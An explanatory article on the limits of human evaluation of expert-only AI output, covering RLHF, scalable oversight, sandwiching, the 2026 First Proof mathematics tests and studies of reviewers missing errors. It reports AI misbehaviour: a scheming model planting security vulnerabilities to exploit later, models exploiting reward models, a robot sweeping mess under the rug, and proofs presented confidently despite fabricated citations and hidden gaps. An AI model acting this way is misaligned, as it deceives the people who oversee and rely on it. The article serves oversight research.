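# AI outputs that only experts can check, and the limits of human evaluation

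## What does it mean that only an expert can check an output?

An expert-only output is AI-generated work that only a specialist in its subject can reliably check for correctness. Typical examples are a mathematical proof, a medical diagnosis and a long report on a body of research. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write all of these just as fluently when the content is wrong. A non-specialist may see that a diagnosis is clear and well organised but be unable to tell that it is wrong. This would be a subtle error, meaning a mistake that makes an output wrong without making it look wrong to a non-specialist.

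Subtle errors matter because AI developers rely on human judgement both to train models and to evaluate them. During training, people's opinions of a model's outputs shape what it learns, so a mistaken opinion changes the model itself. In evaluations, developers, customers and governments use people's verdicts to decide how good a model is and whether it is safe to release. A mistaken verdict gives them a false belief about the model. Evaluators with the same knowledge as the training raters will tend to miss the same errors, which means evaluations can fail to reveal faults introduced in training.

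### Human judgement as a training signal

The standard way to train a model on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Hanada (2026), in the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes a procedure that can be summarized in four steps.

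1. Sample outputs. Developers give the model a prompt x and have it generate two responses, y and y′.
2. Collect ratings. People read the two responses and choose the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because absolute scores are inconsistent: two people, or one person on two days, may give the same answer different marks.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, trained to predict the human ratings, which assigns a number r(x, y) to any response. If people preferred y to y′, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer y. A reward model that puts y ahead by 2 gives this preference a probability of 0.88 and pays a small loss, 0.13. If it puts y behind by 2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.
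4. Optimise against the reward model. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses in proportion to their scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift away from those it gave before this stage.

The reward model saves labour, since human ratings are slow and expensive and a trained model can score any number of responses. The penalty is needed because the reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything the raters saw, and a language model trained hard enough to raise its score can produce nonsense that scores well.

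The second step collects raters' preferences, and everything afterwards follows from them. None of the four steps measures correctness. Raters' approval is a good stand-in for correctness when they can tell right from wrong, but the two diverge when they can't. A model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's basic difficulties.

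Describing that difference requires a standard outside the rater's opinion. Researchers call it ground truth, the answer or verdict they treat as correct when they score a model or a human judge. A judge can make two kinds of error relative to ground truth. A false approval is a wrong output that the judge accepts (many papers call it a false positive). A false alarm is a correct output, or a correct step in one, that the judge marks as wrong. Hanada points out that both errors can affect training on ratings. Raters who cannot follow a correct answer may mark it down, which teaches the model to avoid work beyond their understanding, and they may reward a wrong answer because it looks convincing.

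### Human judgement as evidence

Some evaluations don't need a human verdict. If the task is to write a program, researchers can run the program to test it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024) calls these outcome-based evaluations. He says they don't settle questions such as which of two answers is better, whether a statement is true, or whether somebody came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Researchers also don't want to test for harm by letting it happen. For such questions, Leike says, the ground truth is "out there somewhere", but researchers usually have only proxies for it, most commonly a person's answer.

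How useful a reviewer's judgment is depends on how often they approve wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, and a single accuracy figure can hide both rates. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are correct. A reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time and rejects no correct outputs, but misses all ten errors. The figure that matters for oversight is the share of wrong outputs approved, which is 100% in this example.

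A reviewer can correctly reject an output for the wrong reason, which makes the rejection worth less than it seems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on oversight measures whether the judge reached the right verdict on a solution, and much less of it measures whether the judge found the actual flaw. A reviewer who rejects a bad proof because of a harmless oddity in its notation gets full marks on the first measure, but there is little reason to expect the same reviewer to do well on the next proof. The paper's collection of test problems therefore identifies the error in each flawed solution.

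### Who is able to check

Outputs differ widely in who can check them, and three cases mark out the range.

Anyone can check a sorted list. To check a thousand names in alphabetical order, a person compares each name with the next and confirms that the list contains the same names as the original. A short program can do the same. The check doesn't require any knowledge of how the sorting works.

It takes a specialist to check a proof in metric geometry, the branch of mathematics that studies spaces through the distances between their points. An outsider with some mathematics can follow the layout and check the algebra, but cannot tell whether a theorem the proof cites applies to the space in question, or whether a step introduced with "clearly" is routine or a gap in the argument. A specialist can tell, given time, which is why First Proof, a 2026 test of AI systems on research-level mathematics,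 needed specialist readers.

Nobody can yet check with confidence whether a future AI model will be safe. The direct test would be to give the model real opportunities to cause serious harm and watch what it does, and no responsible developer can run it. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, explain, researchers have to measure substitutes: how a model answers questions designed to test its honesty, how smaller models behave after researchers have deliberately given them a flaw, what signs of trouble appear in a model's internal activity. Somebody must then judge how much these results say about the new model in use, and there is no better-informed specialist to ask whether that judgement was right. (The paper, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, goes on to argue that safety research done by AI systems will contain undetected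 errors.)

In these cases the reviewer lacks knowledge, but reviewers can also lack time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) mentions both obstacles: an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or it may operate outside the reviewer's expertise. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, similarly note that people who have AI write software for them may lack the training or the time to verify the result. A rough way to separate the obstacles is to imagine giving the reviewer another month. A competent programmer would get through a very large program in that time, but generally still couldn't check the geometry proof without becoming a geometer. An output is expert-only in the strict sense if extra time alone does not help, though in practice the obstacles usually occur together because experts are scarce and expensive.

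The boundaries also move. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, and that much of current practice depended on this. Once they no longer could, he expected developers to be raising a model's score on a test they could not inspect and only partly trusted.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

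A task can have a clear standard and still be hard to check, as the geometry proof shows. Bowkis and colleagues, building on earlier work by Leike, use terms that help separate how clear a standard is from how hard it is to apply.

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. With a fuzzy task, it is hard to say exactly what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may differ. The paper treats the distinction as a spectrum. Recognising a bus in a photograph counts as fuzzy because hardly anyone could write down the rule they use, yet people do it almost without error. Deciding what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, and people often get it wrong.

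This last sort of failure defines a hard-to-supervise task, which is one that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If each rater had an independent 70% chance of recognising a good answer, the majority verdict of a hundred or so raters would almost always be right, so adding raters would correct for bad judgement. But if a certain kind of mistake fools most people, adding raters only makes the wrong verdict more certain. Errors that raters share also give a model a consistent pattern to learn in training, which scattered errors do not.

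Experts can fail in this way too. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct the mistake because they could test the idea and try others. Researchers correct mistakes less well in fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

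A proof in metric geometry is an expert-only output on a crisp task, while the safety of a future model is a fuzzy question on which even expert judgement is in doubt. The tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call relatively hard to supervise fall between these two, because a domain expert can judge them easily and a non-expert cannot. These are the useful ones for research, since the expert's verdict can serve as ground truth while researchers study how well the non-expert judges.

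### Hidden errors, open disagreements and deception

Two reviewers may reach opposite verdicts for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One reviewer may have noticed an error that the other missed. Their disagreement tends to end once that reviewer points to the error, such as a proof that fails because it applies a theorem about bounded spaces to an unbounded one. Pointing does not help if both reviewers have seen everything relevant but weigh it differently, as when two scientists agree on what an experiment found but disagree about how far it bears on a larger claim.

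When an error is merely hard to see, the rate of false approvals measures how often reviewers miss real errors. But when competent people disagree even after full discussion, a "wrong" verdict may only be a minority opinion, so scoring reviewers against the majority measures conformity. Plenty of real work contains both errors and disputed judgments. For example, a medical report may misquote a drug dose, which is an error, and also recommend surgery over watchful waiting, a choice on which good doctors may differ.

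An error can be an honest mistake or deliberate deception. An honest mistake has no hidden aim behind it. One obvious source of such mistakes in language models is their basic training, which, as Hanada explains, rewards plausible continuations of a text rather than true ones. When a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking. Researchers call deliberate deception scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Leike gives the example of a model that slips small security vulnerabilities into the software it writes and exploits them once enough have accumulated.

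Outputs that only an expert can check are a problem even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone. A reviewer who cannot recognise a security hole will approve a program that contains one by accident, and a rater who cannot follow a proof will reward one that contains an unintended error. Bowkis and colleagues explicitly set scheming aside and still expect serious undetected errors. Deception would make checking harder, because the errors would be wherever the reviewer is least likely to look.

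### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which addressed a narrower problem, that thorough checking takes too long to repeat for every training example. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The designers want the user to be happy with the office after examining it in detail for a few hours, but the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can pass those checks by sweeping the mess under the rug, although the user could always find the mess by inspecting the office carefully. Later writers also use the term for cases where careful inspection may not be enough. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues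 (2022) ask for supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Cost also remains a problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that even if people could judge any single action of a very powerful model, judging all of them would cost too much, so developers hand most of the work to cheaper AI judges. These are less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace, and typically weaker than the models they oversee.

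Anyone who invents such a method needs to find out whether it works, but no one can grade the supervision of an output that no one can check. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this by using outputs that some people can check and others cannot. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. Non-experts use the oversight method under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end. Bowman and colleagues borrow Cotra's example of people with no medical training who try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. When the non-experts believe they have succeeded, clinicians examine the result. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method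 and repeat the exercise. They aim to find a method that works on the first attempt, which people could then trust without clinicians available to check the results.

The sandwiching design is still in use. Zhou and colleagues apply it to people who want a website built but cannot specify or verify one professionally, although in most of their tests AI models stood in for both the user and the expert evaluator. As Leike explained in his 2024 talk, sandwiching works only as long as researchers can hire somebody who knows better. It can show whether a method helps a non-geometer judge a geometry proof, but researchers can only extrapolate from that to whether the method would help a geometer judge a proof that no geometer can follow.

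## What do errors that only specialists notice look like?

Research mathematics has the best public record of subtle errors in AI output. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, and in 2026 a group of them began publishing AI-written proofs with expert accounts of their errors. Their project, First Proof, ran three rounds that year, in February, June and October. Most of its problems are lemmas, minor theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to larger results. The people who set the problems had already found proofs but not published them, so AI systems could not look up the answers and the organisers had a correct solution to compare with each attempt.

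### Three rounds of First Proof

For the informal first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten questions with proofs of roughly five pages or less and released their own answers about a week later. They also put the questions to two of the best public models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that the team got confident proofs of all ten statements, of which two were correct. Tammy Kolda, who set one of the two questions answered correctly, found that the model's method needed less computation than hers. The models rarely admitted failure. On a question about graphs, ChatGPT replied that it could not answer and offered a partial result, while Gemini presented a finished proof that became very vague towards the end.

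OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model, some human supervision and feedback from experts. When it posted the attempts, its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave the number as at least five. The company, which has mathematicians on its staff, had at first believed its answer to problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading First Proof's commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google's system seemed to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one, and the two companies' models together solved perhaps eight. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands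 of pages of garbage".

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and arranged a formal review (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They chose ten problems with known proofs of at most eight pages. In preliminary tests, several leading models had solved none of these problems. The organisers gave four systems 24 hours and no further help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times to work on a problem and check the drafts. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions. There were 39 rather than 40 because a technical fault stopped one harness from returning a solution to one problem. Two or three specialists reviewed each solution, which was labelled with an animal's name instead of the system's.

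The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. They were to ask for minor revisions to a solution with a mathematical error only if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that the fix would not need checking. Solutions in the top two grades passed. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, five of them as flawless, while the editors asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. In at least five of the 22 failed solutions, the system acknowledged that its solution was incomplete, although in one of these it then continued as if it were giving a full proof. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

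In October the length limit for the known proofs rose to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, an academic harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that ProofCouncil ran on, solved seven on its own. Between them, the systems solved all ten. Another entrant, which ran on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

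This round also introduced negative marks for wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of 0.5 or better counted as correct, and an unanswered problem scored zero. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege, an Anthropic tool that runs on the model Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems unanswered and solved three of the other five. A missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong proof because a reviewer can't approve it by mistake.

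### Where the errors are

The June referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest step, sometimes saying it followed from "standard arguments" and sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the result. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, described this as an unusual "texture".

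ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8 is a clear example. The problem was about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence. The referees found the writing generally lucid and readable, but the answer covered easy material at length and gave only one vague paragraph to the most crucial step. That paragraph cited important works in the field that had nothing to do with the claim.

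In problem 4, on metric geometry, the same model took a more drastic shortcut. It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one in the question and deduced the answer from it. It attributed the theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. A reader could check the paper, but would need some training to be sure that the theorem isn't there in different notation.

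Specialists can also recognise a claim as too strong before they find a mistake in its proof. Problem 3 was to determine when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones has at least a certain chance of reaching its average. ChatGPT based its answer on two lemmas that the cited sources do not contain. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker form of the first would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which nobody has proved. A reader who did not know about the conjecture would have taken the lemma for an ordinary technical inequality with a citation.

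A non-specialist can check mainly the routine steps, which these systems usually get right. Each correct step makes the author look more competent, so the reader may trust the proof too much by the time they reach the decisive step. People often judge human writers this way, with some reason, since a person who can handle the details usually understands the argument. Mohammed Abouzaid, another of the organisers, told Scientific American that the models made some mistakes that no human who knew what the words meant would make. Litt said that the models overstate results from the literature or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

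The quality of the writing was a poor guide to whether the mathematics was correct. On problem 7, one harness used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect and wrote that one fact "structurally mandates" another, but its mathematics was right. The referees called two correct solutions to problem 6 flawless but hard to follow. A reviewer who judged by the writing could have approved ChatGPT's flawed proof about matroids and rejected these two.

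Some of the errors were failures to credit a source. Several solutions to problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it for the borrowed argument. One used the same labels and matched the paper line by line in places. The mathematics in three of these solutions was sound enough to pass. Only someone who knew Schwartz's paper would have noticed the copying, which the organisers said would count as plagiarism in a human submission.

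### One rejected proof, seen by two readers

Abouzaid and colleagues published an editors' summary of each solution in the June round. The summary of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5 describes an error that a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint.

The problem concerns a quantity that varies along a line and over time, like the temperature along a thin rod. Heat spreads through the rod, random noise disturbs it at every point, and the temperature gets an infinitely sharp push wherever it equals zero. Both ends stay at zero. The question is whether the process has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution over temperature profiles that doesn't change over time. If there were two, the rod's long-run behaviour could depend on how it started. Standard methods for ruling out a second invariant measure fail because the push at zero is too irregular. The three mathematicians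 who set the problem took four to five weeks to solve it.

A non-specialist would find ChatGPT's solution presented as a complete proof with no extra assumptions. The first part correctly shows that an invariant measure exists. The solution doesn't acknowledge any gap, and it highlights the most important step, as a careful author would. It calls one property the "key point" in proving uniqueness and cites a known result to establish it.

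The referee knew that the cited result is weaker than ChatGPT claimed. The result concerns absolute continuity, which here means that if the invariant measure μ gives a set of profiles probability zero, the process also has probability zero of being in that set at a random later time. The result guarantees this for almost every starting profile, meaning all except a set to which μ gives probability zero, but ChatGPT cited it as if it covered every starting profile.

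A simpler process shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a marble rolls around forever in whichever of two sealed rooms it starts in. The process has at least two invariant measures, one for each room. Let μ be the one for the first room. A marble that starts there never leaves, so absolute continuity can hold for μ-almost every starting point. The entire second room is an exception, but it has measure zero under μ. The "almost every" version can therefore hold for a process with more than one invariant measure, so it cannot establish uniqueness.

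All three referees recommended rejection. The editors wrote that the incorrect citation had concealed the central difficulty. ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem, which the referees rated essentially flawless, shows how much was missing. It proved absolute continuity directly, using a recent technique for controlling irregular random terms, and reached a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had. ProofCouncil also relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but spent $313 on the problem, compared with $11 for the single query.

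The referees' main complaint about the correct proof was its presentation. The proof did not explain why its central lemma mattered before proving it, left some notation undefined and omitted a citation where it relied on a source. The wrong proof labelled its key point clearly, so a reader who judged the two by how well they signposted the argument could easily have preferred the wrong one.

### Four kinds of failure

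*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the errors from First Proof's February round into four types, using comments by the mathematicians who set the questions.

| Failure | What the model does | Example from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | Invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution | On a question in algebraic topology, models cited lemmas that do not exist and, in one run, an entire invented paper |
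| Premise smuggling | States a substantial claim as background knowledge, without proof or source | A model assumed that two probability distributions from quantum field theory were equivalent, which is false in three dimensions |
| Silent reformulation | Solves an easier or already solved problem in place of the original | The question ruled out a trivial way of building a random process, and the model used it anyway |
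| Compatibility gap | Gets each local step right but does not check that the steps fit together | A model smoothed a surface near each corner but did not show that the smoothed pieces could be joined |

Each type of error takes different knowledge to catch. A librarian could expose an invented paper. A reader can catch silent reformulation by comparing the result closely with the question, though in research mathematics the two may differ by only one technical word. A smuggled premise can be a true and famous theorem or a falsehood written in the same style, and the reader has to know which it is.

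Compatibility gaps are harder still to notice because each step may look correct on its own. Abouzaid, who had set the question about smoothing surfaces, could tell that two of the models' proofs must contain a gap, since neither discussed whether the choices made at the corners and edges were compatible. In one of them, he found the error only after a careful reading. The error was a claim that one can choose separate neighbourhoods around the edges and around the corners. An edge ends at a corner, so a neighbourhood of the whole edge must overlap any neighbourhood of that corner. A layperson can understand this mistake once someone points it out, but finding it took an expert who already knew that something was missing.

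Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then tested how common smuggled premises were. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than those in First Proof, write eight proofs answering three of the February questions. All eight were wrong or incomplete. Automated searches matched 16 of the 22 citations to real papers, and the audit confirmed no fabrications among the rest, so checking references would not have been enough to reject any of the proofs. But every proof depended on at least one unsupported claim.

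The audit also included an automated search for such claims. A program looked for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second model judged whether each flagged sentence was an unproved claim that the proof needed. This method caught four of the eight proofs. The four it missed contained no telltale phrases. The model that wrote them had, for example, applied a real theorem in a setting that the theorem does not cover. ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was similar, since a program that only checked that the cited result exists would have found nothing wrong. The sample is too small to say how often each type of failure occurs, and the program was scored against the paper's own manual audit. The results do show that removing suspicious phrases from a proof can make an error harder to find without correcting it.

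### A case from materials science

Specialists have found comparable errors in AI work other than proofs. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Machine-learning models suggested recipes and helped identify the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, the peaks that appear when a crystal scatters X-rays. *Nature* published the paper after peer review.

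Within days, Robert Palgrave, a solid-state chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the identifications. In 2024, he and other chemists published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues), which reviewed the reported products and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. One common error concerned the arrangement of atoms. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions, and the version with shared positions was frequently a compound that chemists already knew.

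The two arrangements can produce very similar diffraction patterns. A calculated curve that follows most of the measured peaks looks like confirmation to a non-specialist, but a crystallographer also looks for the weak extra peaks that an ordered arrangement should produce. As in the rejected proofs, most of the evidence was consistent with the claim, and the evidence that could settle the question was easy to overlook. Unlike in the proofs, human scientists wrote the paper and shared responsibility for the analysis, so the failure was theirs as well as the software's.

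### Did the remaining errors become harder to find?

Error rates on research mathematics fell steeply during 2026. In First Proof's tests, the best public models solved two of ten problems in February. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five in June, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven in October. ProofCouncil solved six of the nine problems it answered in June and nine of ten in October. Its cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888, while the cost of OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36. Each round used different problems, and ten is a small sample, but the permitted length of the human proofs more than doubled over the year, so easier problems probably don't explain the improvement.

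A drop in a model's error rate helps a reviewer less if the remaining errors are harder to notice. Suppose 80% of a model's proofs are wrong and a reviewer misses one wrong proof in five. The reviewer then approves a wrong proof 16% of the time. If a later model is wrong only 30% of the time but the reviewer misses half of its errors, that falls only to 15%. The reviewer would also have more reason to trust the later model. These miss rates are invented. First Proof's scores can't supply real ones because they measure correctness, exposition and attribution, not how hard each error was to find.

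Some indirect evidence suggests that errors become harder to find as systems improve. The weakest system in the June round, a Princeton harness called Momus, tended to fail in obvious ways. On problem 4, its first page contained two inequalities that can be disproved by doubling every length, which multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32. On two other problems it tried to prove the opposite of the truth. Some of the stronger systems' errors took more work to find. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a "fact" that is not in the literature but that the referees thought was probably true, and they spent a long time looking for a proof before the editors rejected the answer. The comparison is imperfect because technical faults had corrupted parts of Momus's run, and because ChatGPT also made an obvious error when it invented a theorem on problem 4.

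In October, First Proof found that frontier models cited the literature substantially better than before, which should also leave fewer errors that a reader can catch by looking up a reference. But the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that stronger models will more often apply real theorems where they do not hold, because they can draw on more theorems, but their experiment did not test this.

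Other evidence suggests that errors don't necessarily become harder to spot as AI systems improve. Siege left half of the October problems unanswered, and ProofCouncil stated clearly in June that its answer to problem 4 was incomplete. Some errors in advanced work are fairly elementary. After OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, it withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen within days, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error.

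Errors seem to have become much rarer, and a larger share of those left in finished-looking proofs now seems to need a specialist to find. The drop in errors is well supported, but the shift toward errors that need a specialist rests on a few comparisons between systems. Testing it properly would mean giving readers wrong proofs from older and newer models and recording how often they approve each kind.

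## How often do people miss errors in polished AI answers?

Researchers can measure how often people miss errors by showing them AI output in which the errors are already known. In most of these experiments, reviewers missed more than half of the errors, and some of those reviewers were doctors checking medical material. Reviewers have done better in some settings, such as correcting clinical notes drafted by software.

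### Non-specialists with a web browser or a chatbot

Someone who can work out the right answer without the model can catch its mistake by comparing answers. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions released in 2023, shows how rarely non-experts can do this. PhD-level experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that the answers are not easy to find by searching the web. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that experts got 65% of the questions right, while skilled non-experts with web access got 34%. Guessing among the four options would get 25%.

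In GPQA, people answered questions rather than reviewing answers, so it doesn't measure missed errors directly. But non-experts who find the right answer a third of the time have little basis for rejecting a wrong one that reads well. Models have since overtaken the experts too. *FrontierScience* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, against an expert baseline of 70%. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, so when an expert and that model disagree about one of these questions, the expert is usually wrong.

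In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get better answers by questioning an unreliable model. Some of the multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. The others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

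| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

A person working with the model did better than either alone, but still scored well below the experts. The averages cover four of the five people hired for each task. The researchers left out one person from each group who scored too high unaided to count as a non-expert (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories).

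The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest confidence the scoring allowed, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 were wrong. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody has answered doesn't get this feedback.

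### Knowing the answer and checking the answer

Participants credited their success to methods such as asking for definitions before asking the question, or restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the gain.

On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern is consistent with participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them. The questioning may still have helped, since people probably asked more about the harder questions.

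If a person answers the questions they know and accepts a model's answers to the rest, the combined score can be higher than either would get alone, even if no one finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 60 of the 100 right, including 18 of those 30. The person answers the 30 correctly and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 42 are right, for a total of 72. In general, if the person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share a of those, the person adds k(1 − a) to the model's accuracy. Here that is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points.

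The gain disappears as *a* approaches 1. A later model might get all 30 of those questions right and 60 of the other 70. The person and the model together would then score 90, the same as the model alone, and the person would approve all ten errors. The strategy worked in 2022 because the model lacked knowledge that ordinary people had.

This explanation doesn't fit the reading task, where the length of the conversation made no difference. Participants there didn't have time to read the whole story, but they could check an answer by asking the model to quote the passage containing it and then looking for the quotation in the story.

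### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In Study 1, 192 people from an online recruitment platform each answered four questions with two options, first alone and then again after a conversation with GPT-3.5. They could not use the web. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand, and they gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. They told participants that the model was usually right, but not always.

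Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, giving 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, so they missed about 63% of the errors. The overall accuracy implies that they also failed to accept about 18% of the model's correct answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants lost more correct answers this way than they gained by catching errors.

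Of the 72 catches, 40 came from good questioning, in which participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time, because its replies varied from one conversation to the next. The other 12 had causes such as a slip in entering the answer, or came from participants who had learned nothing useful. By that count, questioning exposed about one in five of all the errors. Recchia and colleagues doubt that it would work even this well on a model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another, or one that is skilled at deception.

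Study 2 gave people more time, better pay and web access. Each of the 106 participants, all freelancers in the UK, worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's argument for its answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without any other AI. One group also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

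GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. People without the list scored 74% and people with it scored 73%. Together, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research, and on average they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread. Ten more people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%. Two of them scored near 90%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two others scored below 60%.

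The list of suggested questions may have failed because the questions were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help a non-expert. In the first wave of participants, people who received the list did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%).

More worryingly, participants tended to be more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was still true in a second wave, where the researchers offered an extra $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants could tell them apart to some extent.

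Reviewers who can't judge the content of an answer may judge it by its appearance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of language-model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply even when the answer is wrong.

### Doctors and other specialists

Several medical studies have tested whether specialists, who have the knowledge that these participants lacked, do better. The studies gave clinicians AI output with known errors, and the clinicians did poorly.

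In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Sam Ashoo (2026) describes a September 2026 study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians read medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of its hallucinations (statements the model had made up), and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They were no better at detecting mistakes that would have had more serious consequences. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

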